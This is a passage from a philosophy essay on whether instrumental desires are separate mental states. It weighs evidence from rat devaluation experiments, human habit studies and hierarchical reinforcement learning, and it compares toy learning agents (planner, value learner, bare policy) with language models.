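Adams and Dickinson ran the first successful test of this kind in 1981, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In several later sessions, one group ate the pellets and was then injected with lithium chloride, which made them sick. A comparison group had the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those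 that had learned to associate the pellets with sickness pressed less than the others, even though pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked.

The reductive view predicts this result, but so does a separate-state view on which the desire to press still depends on the desire for the pellets. Only results in which the rat keeps pressing could distinguish the two views.

### Three reasons to keep pressing

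A rat that keeps pressing for food it would refuse may be acting from habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as responses that an animal's surroundings trigger automatically, without any thought of the goal. The rat has learned to press when it is in that box, and what pressing leads to no longer matters, so a habit of this kind is not a desire for anything.

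The rat may instead have come to want to press for its own sake, as Allport's banker came to want the sea. Or it may have formed a desire to press when the food was worth having, stored that desire, and not yet revised it. Only in this last case would the rat have a stray instrumental desire.

The woman who looks for another route to CoffeeWorld is not acting merely from habit, and experimenters could test rats the same way by putting the lever behind a barrier. A rat with only a habit has learned a response to a familiar scene, so it has no reason to climb over. To tell a stored desire from a final one, experimenters could remind the rat of the spoiled food while it is at the lever. The standard devaluation test includes neither the barrier nor the reminder. It measures how often the rat presses, and a rat with a habit, a stored desire or a final desire would keep pressing.

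### What long training does to rats

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depends on how much training a rat has had. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. After much longer training they keep pressing, and most researchers conclude that pressing has become a habit.

The amount of practice needed to form a habit varies widely. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when a rat is free to press throughout a long session. But when he and his colleagues trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, the rats still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. These rats could earn food during only about half of the tones. When food was available during every tone, a habit did develop, even though the experimenters had matched the number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that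 animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward is completely predictable.

Other findings also favor habit over a stored desire. Bouton notes that a habit weakens when the rat is tested in a different box, and that moving the rat or giving it an unexpected reward can make its pressing depend on the food's value again. We would expect this if the old surroundings triggered the response. It is less clear why a different box would weaken a desire to press, although surroundings do remind people of things they want. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) gives similar evidence from rats with two levers, each with its own signal. Their pressing depended on the particular signals and persisted after devaluation.

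Long practice can't fully explain persistent pressing, however. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. Letting them fill up on the food beforehand reduced pressing after 8 days, but not after 2 or 16. After two days, a rat has had little time to form a habit or start wanting to press for its own sake. It may not yet have learned exactly what pressing produces. If so, it lacks a means-end belief, and its persistence isn't evidence either way about desires for means.

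A sequence of movements can also persist after its outcome is devalued. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review, describes an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues in which rats sometimes pressed a lever and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes only pressed the lever. Devaluing the food had less effect on the combined movement than on the single presses. If a rat runs through a practiced sequence as a unit, it need not want each step separately, just as someone typing a familiar password doesn't form a desire to press each key.

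### Rats that have to taste the food again

Rats also show a different kind of persistence after very little training, which is harder to dismiss as habit. In experiments published in 1991, Balleine and Dickinson had thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose solution in a single session, then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. The injection alone did not reduce the rats' pressing the next time. Only rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness prepares a rat to find sucrose disgusting, but that the rat has to taste it to learn that its value has changed. They call this incentive learning.

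The psychologist Robert Rescorla then found that rats could reduce their responses without tasting the food again. Balleine and Dickinson's rats, unlike Rescorla's, had to push open a panel to reach their reward, and they did push it less often immediately after the illness. This suggested that an action's distance from the reward might matter. In 1995, Balleine, Dickinson and two colleagues therefore removed the panel and trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to earn a food pellet.

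When these rats had filled up on their ordinary food, they performed the closing action less often but the opening action as often as before. If they had also eaten some of the pellets while full, they performed the opening action less often too. Eating the pellets made no further difference to the closing action.

Balleine and colleagues obtained the same pattern with illness. Sixteen thirsty rats learned the sequence with water as the reward, then had one half-hour session in which the sequence earned sucrose. Eight received an injection that made them ill immediately afterward, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the two groups performed the opening action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the closing action less. In a second experiment, another sixteen rats all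 received the immediate injection. The experimenters then removed the lever and the chain and gave half the rats thirty small servings of sucrose and the other half thirty of water. In the unrewarded test that followed, the rats given sucrose performed the opening action less often than those given water.

The rat kept performing the opening action, which used to lead to sucrose, even though sucrose now disgusted it. This looked at first like a stray instrumental desire. It is unlikely to have been a habit or a final desire, because tasting sucrose with no lever or chain present should not weaken either. Whatever kept the rat performing the action depended on how much it valued sucrose.

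Balleine and colleagues suggest that the rat relies on the value it stored for sucrose when it last drank some, and that the illness doesn't change that value until the rat tastes sucrose again. They explain the final action by a different process, in which seeing something closely associated with food excites the rat, and the illness removes this excitement at once. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which a signal for food increased the final action but not the first. They also consider whether the two actions remind the rat of different features of the sucrose, and whether the illness at first reduces the appeal of only the most noticeable ones.

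*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) provides some evidence for a stored value. Rats with damage to a brain area that processes taste learned to press levers and pull chains normally. But filling up on a food had less effect than usual on how hard they worked for it. This difference appeared only when no food arrived during the test. Apparently, when there is no food to taste, an undamaged rat needs a memory of what the food is now worth.

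If this explanation is right, the stored value belongs to the end, not the means. Similarly, a woman who eats oysters and is ill during the night might still plan the next morning to go back to the oyster bar, and find that she can't bear oysters only when she smells them. Until then, she still wants oysters, or at least expects to enjoy them, so she still has all the grounds for her plan. The rat's first action may likewise rest on an outdated opinion of sucrose. This resembles the suggestion that the woman in the CoffeeWorld case still believes that the coffee is good.

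A defender of the separate-state view could reply that the rat has a stored desire to perform the first action in the sequence, and that tasting sucrose weakens this desire. But the desire would have to weaken without the rat seeing the lever or the chain. It would therefore have to follow the value of sucrose very closely, and nothing in these experiments seems to distinguish it from the value of sucrose combined with knowledge of the sequence.

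The desire for the food itself is harder for the reductive view to explain. *Motivational control of goal directed action*, a paper by Dickinson and Balleine, argues that an animal learns how much an outcome is worth in each state of need by experiencing it in that state. A rat that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry may therefore press just as much when full, until it has eaten the pellets while full. If it wanted the pellets only to relieve its hunger, its desire for them isn't a final desire, yet it persists after the hunger is gone.

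But the rat may want the pellets for their taste, which it has known only when hungry, so that its final desire is based on a mistaken expectation. Or it may want to feel as good as the pellets made it feel before, and mistakenly believe they would do so again. In both cases, a final desire and a belief about means would still explain why the rat presses the lever. We can't ask the rat why it wanted the pellets, so the experiment leaves both explanations open.

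### Trying to give people habits

Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to make people form habits in a laboratory. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

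De Wit and colleagues tried five times to find a similar effect of long training. The last two attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure, though without a brain scanner.

| What people worked for | Number of people | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a mild electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials with each signal |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal |
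| Pictures of coins, worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials with each signal |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | One day or three (on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses) |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | One day or three (on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses) |

To devalue an outcome, the experimenters disconnected one electrode, took out one earpiece, announced that certain coins would now subtract points, or offered unlimited amounts of one snack. People usually adjusted well. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the still-connected wrist. More training did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the five experiments, and in both snack experiments a statistical comparison gave moderate evidence that it had no such effect.

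This doesn't show that people lack habits. Some participants kept responding for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, and de Wit and colleagues point out that longer training might have changed the results. They also note that the test can't distinguish a strong habit from a weak ability to act on one's goals, so someone who presses for a snack she has tired of may have an ordinary habit and be bad at overriding it.

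The failures are also weak evidence against stray desires in people. When an experimenter takes out an earpiece and explains that it will make no more noise, the participant will almost certainly notice that pressing the pedal for that ear is now pointless. The snack experiments made this less obvious, but the instructions reminded people that they could stop if they wanted no more of a food. These procedures would therefore have removed any stray desires as effectively as they prevented habits from showing.

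More recent experiments have managed to induce habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that people played in daily life. Those who had played longer were less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to stay flexible despite getting more practice and more rewards. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), a single session of about an hour produced inflexible responses. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in the first version of the task and about 30 percent in a revised version. They have not yet compared its results with other laboratory tasks or with people's habits outside the laboratory. Both experiments make it more plausible that practice produces habits in people as it does in rats, but neither was designed to test whether someone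 who keeps responding still wants to.

### A choice in two steps

The devaluation test changes an outcome's value only once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a task in which each option's value kept changing, to measure how people revised their choices from one trial to the next.

Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds of a game. A round began with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own colored screen, but 30 percent of the time it led to the other symbol's screen. There the player made another choice, which might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout the game, but the connections between symbols and screens stayed the same.

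Suppose the left symbol usually leads to the blue screen and the right symbol to the pink one. A player chooses left, but this time gets the pink screen and wins. If she works out her next choice from what she wants and what she knows about the game, she should now be more inclined to choose right, because right is more likely to lead back to pink. If she stores a value for each symbol and raises the chosen symbol's value after a win, she will be more inclined to choose left again.

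Players used both stored values and values worked out from the structure of the game. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but this tendency also depended on whether they had reached the screen in the usual way. In the best-fitting model of their choices, stored values had a typical weight of 61 percent and worked-out values had 39 percent. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in learning from reward, also reflected both. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) also found a mixture in people with alcohol use disorder.

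The stored value looks like good evidence for the separate-state view. The player has reason to choose a symbol only for the screen it leads to, but after an unusual win she is drawn to the left symbol more than her desire for money and her knowledge of the game can justify. As with Jane's exercise class, a loose connection between the player's desire and her belief couldn't easily explain the extra attraction.

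A defender of the reductive view could reply that the player may have misjudged the game and briefly believed that left was the better way to win, in which case her choice follows from her desire and her belief. The defender could also reply that the stored value may be only a tendency to repeat what worked, rather than a desire.

The second reply is the more natural one because many researchers identify stored values of this kind with habits, but the evidence for that identification is poor. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on stored values in this task were no worse at adjusting to devaluation. In an exploratory analysis of the phone game, reliance on stored values was associated with flexible behavior rather than habits. So the task may not measure what makes people keep pressing. These results are compatible with a stored desire, but they don't show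 that there is one.

Daw and colleagues found that people's choice of symbol depended partly on whether they won and partly on the value they had already learned to give the colored screen they reached. Reaching a good screen seems to have worked as a reward even though it paid nothing. What this shows about instrumental desires depends on what a desire is. If reaching the screen was a reward, Schroeder's learning theory of desire suggests that the players wanted to reach it, and that this desire influenced their choices in a way that their desire for money alone did not. If a desire is a disposition to act, the same result may show only how the disposition was learned.

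### The truck and the package

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked more directly for a response to a means that is separate from any response to the end. They started from a machine learning method that divides a task into parts. The system gets a real reward for finishing the task and an internal "pseudo-reward" for finishing each part. In making coffee, for example, adding the cream might earn a pseudo-reward, while the real reward comes with the first sip.

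People in the experiment used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then deliver the package to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a place that was farther from the truck but kept the whole journey the same length. This was bad news about reaching the package, but it made no difference to the delivery. For comparison, on other trials the package jumped to a place that was the same distance from the truck as before.

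The bad news about the package produced a dip in the brain waves of nine people, similar to the one that follows disappointing news about a reward. In another thirty people, who did the task in a scanner, the bad news increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which also responds to setbacks. In an experiment with fourteen people, moving the package closer activated part of the ventral striatum on one side of the brain.

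The researchers tested whether people had come to want the package for its own sake, as Mill's miser came to want money, by giving 22 other people a choice between two packages. If reaching a package were rewarding in itself, they should have preferred one they could reach sooner. Instead, they chose almost entirely by the length of the whole journey, and the distance to the package had no detectable effect. So the experiment rules out a final desire for the package, one of the three explanations, unless that desire was too weak to influence a choice. Habit is not a good explanation either, since the driver's brain reacted to news about the package before the driver had responded to it.

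The reductive view doesn't obviously predict this result. Someone who wants only to make the delivery, and knows that the journey is as long as ever, has no reason to be disappointed. Yet her brain seems to track her progress toward the package separately. Defenders of the separate-state view believe in this sort of state. It also fits their claim that a desire for a means needn't add force of its own, since it adds nothing to her preference for one package over another.

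Later work has made the finding less secure. In *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues moved the package closer for thirty people and found that activity in the same part of the brain rose again. Because activity there rises after both good and bad news about the package, it may reflect surprise rather than how well things are going. They did not find the earlier response in the ventral striatum, although Mas-Herrero (2019) notes that other researchers had reported one there. When the same event also changed the prospects for the final reward, only that change affected activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. *Neuronal encoding in prefrontal cortex* reports the signal in only a small population of cells in two monkeys doing a version of the task.

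Even a reliable signal might only reflect how someone keeps track of her progress. A person driving to a package has to track where it is and how soon she will get there, and her brain might register a change in that estimate whether or not she has a separate desire to reach the package. Smith could describe this as part of what connects her desire for the delivery with her belief about the package. To establish that the signal belongs to a desire, researchers would need to show that it does something a desire does, such as helping her learn better ways to reach packages.

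### Looking for a stray in the laboratory

None of these experiments clearly contradicts Cox's claim that nobody has observed a stray instrumental desire. Rats with long training keep working for a reward that has lost its value, but probably from habit. Rats that haven't tasted the spoiled sucrose may still want it. Players of the two-step game give some choices more weight than they should, but they still want the money and still believe that the symbols lead to it. Drivers who react to news about the package still intend to deliver it. The best candidate for a counterexample is the full rat that works for food it learned to value when it was hungry, but even that rat may just have a mistaken belief.

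The experiments do weaken the argument that Cox bases on the claim, because they suggest that people could easily miss a stray. Rats that had not yet tasted the sucrose seemed to have an ordinary interest in it, and the difference appeared only because experimenters spoiled the reward in one place, tested the action in another and prevented any reminder in between. Those conditions rarely occur together in everyday life.

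A better test would cancel the delivery instead of moving the package. During a break, people would learn, without any mention of packages, that the house has closed and that deliveries no longer earn anything. They would then find the truck on an unfamiliar map with the usual road blocked. Someone with only a habit should make the old joystick movements or none at all. If a driver works out a new route to the package, she presumably wants to reach it, and the experimenters could then ask her what she wants it for. A stray would be the most likely explanation if she remembered that the house had closed, didn't expect to be paid, and lost interest in the package as soon as she heard the question.

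## What each view says of machines that never work out means from ends

Some computer programs reliably take the means to an end although nothing in them represents how the means leads to the end. Psychologists have to infer from a rat's behavior whether it has stored a desire for a means, but a programmer can inspect a small program directly. Since nobody disputes what happens inside these programs, we can use them to compare what each view counts as wanting a means.

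These programs learn by reinforcement, which Butlin (2022) describes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* as a repeated exchange between a program, called an agent, and its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, performs an action, and receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to select actions based on its observations. A learned value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action or a situation. A world model records which states follow which actions, often with an estimate of the reward in each state. The best policy earns the most reward over a whole run, so an agent may have to pass up a small reward now to get a larger one later.

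### Three ways to fetch a key

Suppose an agent starts in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin earns 3 and ends the run. Taking the key earns nothing, but the key opens a chest in the next room, and opening the chest earns 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, which is a common way to make agents prefer earlier rewards.

The first agent is a planner. Its world model records that fetching the key leads to the chest and that opening the chest earns 10. Whenever it has to choose, it looks ahead, multiplies 10 by 0.9 to get 9 for the key, compares that with 3 for the coin, and fetches the key. It doesn't store the 9 for later choices. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps tables of where each action leads and what reward to expect there, and searches a fixed number of steps ahead.

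The second agent, a value learner, has no world model. It stores one number for each action in each room and picks the action with the highest number. After acting, it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, γ is 0.9, Q(s, a) is the stored number for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is the highest number for any action now available. The agent then moves the stored number part of the way toward the corrected figure, say half. If all the numbers start at zero, the first successful trip raises the number for opening the chest to 5 and leaves the number for fetching the key at 0. On the second trip, fetching the key brings the agent to a room where the best action has a stored number of 5, so the corrected figure for the key is 4.5 and the key's stored number rises to 2.25. After the third trip it is 4.5. After enough trips, the numbers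 settle at 10 for the chest and 9 for the key. As Butlin puts it, the method passes credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it.

The third agent is a bare policy, which is just a table of probabilities. After each training run, a separate program raised the probability of whatever the agent had done, in proportion to the reward that followed. The trained table gives a probability of 0.95 to fetching the key and 0.05 to taking the coin. It doesn't record how much the chest is worth or what the key is for.

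### When the chest becomes worthless

An observer would have trouble telling these agents apart, since all three nearly always fetch the key. Suppose opening the chest stops earning anything. The experimenter puts each agent in front of the chest, already holding the key, and lets it learn this over many trials without going near the first room. The experimenter then returns it to the start, as in a devaluation test.

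The planner has changed one entry in its model from 10 to 0. It multiplies 0 by 0.9, gets 0 for the key, and takes the coin.

The value learner's number for opening the chest has fallen to nearly 0. But its learning rule corrects only the number for the action it has just taken, so its number for fetching the key is still 9, and it fetches the key. When it reaches the worthless chest, the error is about −9, and the number for fetching the key drops to 4.5. That is still higher than the coin's 3, so the agent fetches the key again, and the number drops to 2.25. On the third run it takes the coin.

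The bare policy may have learned not to open the chest, but it still fetches the key with probability 0.95. Even if training resumes in the first room, the policy may adapt slowly. Under the simplest training rule, a run with no reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they shift only after the one run in twenty in which the agent takes the coin. Without further training, the agent will keep fetching the key.

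| Agent | What it holds about the key | First choice back at the start | What would change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A record that the key leads to the chest | Coin | Nothing further |
| Value learner | The number 9 | Key | Two wasted trips |
| Bare policy | A probability of 0.95 | Key, 19 times in 20 | Retraining in the first room |

The test is informative only if the agents can still learn at the chest. If the experimenter stopped all learning beforehand, the planner would fetch the key too, because its model would still put the chest at 10.

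*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a test much like this. Agents could end a run at either of two places, with rewards of 4 and 2. The researchers then reduced the reward of 4 to 1 and trained the agents only in a small area around that place. An agent without a world model kept heading there when it started outside that area. Three agents with world models had learned the original task equally well, but only one switched to the other place. The other two mostly wandered back and forth and received less reward than the agent without a model. PlaNet and DreamerV2, larger systems that learn models from images, also adapted poorly.

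So having a world model doesn't make an agent a planner. Even the agent that adapted wasn't a pure planner. It stored a value for every position and kept using its model to recalculate the values of randomly chosen positions, including ones it hadn't visited for some time. One of the agents that failed to adapt was almost identical but recalculated only the value of its current position. The agent that adapted therefore had a separate stored value for each means, and those values followed the end closely because the agent kept correcting them. Cox's example of the light and the switch has the same arrangement. An agent that stops pursuing a means when the end loses its worth may still have had a separate state for the means.

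### Working out the 9 each time

The planner fits the reductive view well. The entry for the chest acts as a final desire, and the record that the key leads there acts as a means-end belief. Between choices, the planner contains nothing else that could be a desire for the key. It also shows how the desire and the belief can be suitably related without mentioning wanting the means, which Smith's account did not. The program looks up where fetching the key leads, looks up what that is worth, multiplies, and performs the action with the highest result.

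Someone who holds the separate-state view could point out that the 9 exists for a moment. The two entries cause it, and it determines the choice. If a programmer interrupted the calculation and changed the 9 to a 2, the planner would take the coin, even though its entries for the chest and the key had not changed. The 9 looks like a short-lived desire with its own causal role. Someone who holds the combination view could reply that producing the 9 is just a step in combining the two entries, not a third attitude. This disagreement concerns only the moment of choice, since the planner has no separate standing desire for the key.

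Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents that use a model to search ahead can do something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons. If so, the planner also meets the neutral definition of an instrumental desire, because its entry for the chest and its record about the key show what reason there was to fetch the key.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave an early statement of the idea that an ideal decision system needs no stored desires for means. His 2007 post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a system with four parts: a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In one example, a man is deciding whether to give his sister penicillin. The possible outcomes are that she lives or dies, and the drug matters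 only because it raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. The system calculates the expected utility of each action from the probabilities and utilities of its outcomes. No part of the system is a value for a means, and Yudkowsky wrote that instrumental values have "vanished entirely".

Separate instrumental desires reappear when a system has to plan efficiently, because it can save work by storing a value for an intermediate state that nearly always leads to the goal. Yudkowsky regarded this value as a shortcut that the system should drop when it stops working. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop wants to get into his car, but he wouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, because then getting in would no longer lead to driving.

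The post also says that instrumental values change "in unison" with beliefs about what leads to what. That is true of the ideal system by construction, and the planner behaves the same way. It doesn't follow that people or real machines do, since Yudkowsky presented the ideal system as too inefficient to use. But the post does establish that an agent can take the right means without a separate desire for them, so the separate-state view doesn't have to be true of every rational agent.

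### Storing the 9

The value learner seems at first to fit the separate-state view. It has separate numbers for the key and the chest. The key's number depended on the chest's during learning, but outlasted it when the chest lost its worth. Between the tests at the chest and the third run in the first room, the agent still pursued the key, which was a means to the chest, although it had stopped pursuing the chest.

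But the value learner never had a means-end belief that could have helped cause a desire for the key. It has no record that the key leads to the chest. During learning it visited one room after the other, and the rule used the second room's number to correct the first's, but the agent kept only the result. If a rational explanation requires such a belief, the 9 isn't an instrumental desire, even though it is a separate state.

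One could reply that the 9 is a means-end belief. Butlin describes it as an estimate of how much reward will follow if the agent fetches the key. The agent would then want reward and believe that fetching the key leads to 9 units of it, and its desire to fetch the key could consist of those two states. That would turn a model case of the separate-state view into a case of the reductive view. After the chest becomes worthless, the agent would have a false belief, like the old belief about the coffee that might explain the CoffeeWorld case.

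Whether the 9 is a belief or a desire depends on what makes a representation one or the other. In *Directive Content* (2020; abstract on PhilPeople), Butlin notes that philosophers have no settled way to tell an instruction to perform an action from a description of the action as having a certain value. The 9 has features of both. Like a description, it can be accurate or inaccurate, since there is a fact about how much reward will follow, and the learning rule corrects it when it is wrong. It also works as an instruction, because the agent does whatever has the highest number without consulting anything else about what it wants. If the 9 is only a belief, the desire for reward must be somewhere else, and the only candidate is the rule of picking the highest number. That rule resembles the general desire to take the means to one's ends, which Finlay thought explained nothing.

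It is also hard to say which of the value learner's desires is final. Its 10 for opening the chest and its 9 for fetching the key are both expected rewards for actions, stored in the same table. Yudkowsky compared confusing utilities with expected utilities to a type error in a programming language, but the value learner can't make that mistake because it has no utilities for outcomes. It learned the chest's number directly from reward and the key's number from the chest's, but the table doesn't record the difference. If the learner has an instrumental desire for the key, that desire is instrumental only because of how it arose and how it would change with more experience.

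The 9 is therefore like a stray desire in that it remains after the chest becomes worthless and isn't a final desire, since a few trips remove it. It is an imperfect example because a person should lose a stray desire on putting two thoughts together, whereas the value learner has both numbers the whole time and doesn't compare them until it fetches the key again.

### The bare policy

It is hard to find an instrumental desire in the bare policy on either view. The reductive view requires a final desire and a means-end belief, and the table contains neither. The separate-state view could identify the desire for the key with the probability of 0.95, which does make the agent fetch the key. But a rat's habit of pressing a lever is also an inner state that produces an action, and it isn't a desire. To be an instrumental desire, the probability would have to be linked to some end, and the table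 contains no ends.

There was such a link during training, and the agent fetches the key because doing so used to lead to 10. In Allport's terms, the link is now historical and not functional. Butlin thinks such a history is enough to make something an agent. On his account, an agent is a system that learns to produce outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and so its total reward. He counts some learning methods as sufficient even though the system never represents where its actions lead, and by the same reasoning the bare policy should qualify.

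If a programmer trained a second table only to copy the first, by showing it the right probabilities for each room, the copy would contain the same numbers and behave in the same way. Butlin holds that the copy isn't an agent, because its training was not sensitive to what fetching the key leads to. Some philosophers will think that two identical tables must be alike in everything to do with the mind. Butlin also considers a related proposal, that an action has to come from reasoning at the time, and replies that it would have trouble separating a program that plays Atari games from one that labels pictures. Neither program does much reasoning before it responds, but the Atari program responds as it does because of what its responses lead to.

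Even if Butlin is right about agency, a machine's training history can't explain an instrumental desire. The explanation has to come from what the agent wants and believes, and the fact that a training program once rewarded an action isn't something the agent wants or believes. The programmer may have wanted chests opened and known that keys open them, but that would make fetching the key a means to the programmer's end.

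### Dispositions, roles and interpretations

These verdicts assume that a desire is explicitly represented in the agent. Other theories of desire lead to different verdicts about the bare policy.

The simplest dispositional theory says that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. On this theory, the bare policy wants to fetch the key. But the theory counts too many dispositions as desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The usual version therefore says that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe would bring it about. The bare policy is a table with one response for each room, and it is hard to see how it could have such beliefs.

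A more flexible policy might qualify. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a forum post about wanting in a behaviorist sense, describes wants as targets that a creature reorients toward despite obstacles. One could test a policy for this by moving the key, blocking the doorway, or adding a lever that opens the chest without a key. A table trained in a single room would fail all of these tests. A large neural network trained in thousands of different rooms might find its way around the obstacle, and it might ignore the key when it saw the lever. It would then be disposed to reach the chest by whatever route was available, and a defender of the reductive view could say that its desire for the key is that disposition together with its sensitivity to what opens chests. The network would still output only a probability for each action, so it would take experiments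 on trained networks to find out whether it produces those probabilities through something like the planner's calculation.

On another version, a desire is a state whose function is to produce an action, whether or not it succeeds. Butlin, following other philosophers, thinks that learning can give a state a function just as natural selection can. If so, the 0.95 could have the function of getting the key fetched. It might equally have the function of getting the chest opened, because training preserved it for that. A defender of the theory would have to choose between these functions before saying whether the bare policy wants the key as a means or for its own sake.

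Functionalists ask whether an internal state plays enough of a desire's roles. The bare policy's probability affects action but not pleasure, attention or thoughts of what would be good. The value learner's 9 has a slightly stronger case, since it also affects learning and produces something a little like disappointment when the chest turns out to be worthless. It is vague how many roles are enough, but the bare policy has about the weakest case possible for having a desire.

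Interpretationists are more willing to attribute desires to the bare policy. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that on this view a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Before the chest becomes worthless, the bare policy fetches the key, takes it to the chest and opens it. A natural interpretation is that the policy wants what the chest provides and believes that the key opens the chest, and anyone who accepts this should also accept that it wants the key. It would then want a means without having derived it from anything. This verdict is reductive, but the desire for the end and the belief about the means are now facts about a pattern of behavior.

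The interpretation becomes harder to maintain if later training at the chest teaches the policy not to open it. The policy then fetches the key and carries it to the chest, but leaves the chest shut. An interpreter could say that the policy wants the key for its own sake, or that its behavior no longer makes enough sense for it to have desires. The same system could therefore gain or lose a desire for the key because its behavior in the next room changed.

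Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar worry about language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a small change in the wording of a request can change its behavior considerably. One answer they consider is that each conversation creates a different agent with its own desires. Another is that a single desire, such as the desire to please the user, explains all the differences. They find coding agents more suggestive. These systems break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. An interpreter would naturally describe such a system as wanting the tests to pass in order to finish the task.

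Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. One is that the user sets the agent's goals. This may matter to whether the agent has desires of its own, but less to whether a desire is instrumental. An employee may care about a project only because her manager assigned it, and still want the tests to pass as a means to finishing it. A more serious doubt is that the apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training. In that case, the tendency to run tests might be like the 0.95, with no connection to the goal of finishing except that the two usually occur together. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they expect it to become easier for those who think desires are internal representations, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model.

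### When training has ended

The three agents rank differently on Schroeder's theory, which identifies wanting with a role in reward-based learning. Suppose the value learner must cross a corridor to reach the room with the key. Arriving at the key earns no reward, but the 9 stored there raises the number for crossing the corridor, which settles at 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. Reaching the key therefore reinforces earlier actions, much as reaching a good screen did for the players of the two-step game. The planner learns where its actions lead, but it doesn't need the key to reinforce anything. So the value learner has a better claim than the planner to want the key, although only the planner has a record of what the key is for.

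Whether even the value learner wants the key depends on what counts as a reward. According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is to treat it as a reward when one receives it. The value learner receives a reward of 0 for the key, so on a strict reading it doesn't want the key. Pober proposes instead that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. The value learner's stored 9 is roughly such a prediction, so on this theory it seems to want the key. The bare policy doesn't seem to, because it predicts nothing.

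The difference matters because engineers often train a system and then stop, after which nothing it encounters changes its stored numbers. If wanting requires that representations drive learning, the value learner stops wanting anything when its training ends, even though it still fetches the key as before. That is hard to believe. If an injury left a woman unable to learn from rewards, but she still asked for tea every afternoon and enjoyed it, few people would conclude that she no longer wanted it.

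Schroeder could say that a desire requires only that the representation would drive learning if learning were switched on. But a frozen system may lack that capacity, since the program that adjusts the numbers may no longer be present. Or he could follow Butlin, who considers the same problem about agency. If agents are systems that can learn to act for the sake of later reward, a frozen system is no longer an agent. Butlin prefers to say that its outputs still count as actions because of the learning that produced them. A historical theory of desire could similarly say that the frozen value learner keeps its desires. On Pober's theory it also keeps them, but without any appeal to history, because the 9 is still a prediction even if nothing will ever correct it.

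*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, another forum post, suggests a way to separate the two. It imagines an agent that acts on its desires and a demon that keeps adjusting those desires to match the reward. The agent and the demon together maximize reward, but only the agent has the desires. If the demon leaves, the desires remain, but nobody corrects them. On this picture, ending the value learner's training removes the demon and leaves the 9 in place, so an agent whose chest later becomes worthless will never stop wanting the key.

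Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a language model whose stored numbers are fixed after training often answers better after seeing a few examples in the conversation. They use this to defend the claim that such a model can change its beliefs. The point extends to desires only if the model also learns from something that works as a reward within the conversation, as when a user's complaint makes it abandon one approach and try another. If it lost interest in a means as soon as the user said that the end no longer mattered, it would pass a test that the frozen value learner fails. It would then behave like the planner, but the behavior alone wouldn't show whether it had worked anything out.

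## Evidence on whether trained networks derive means internally

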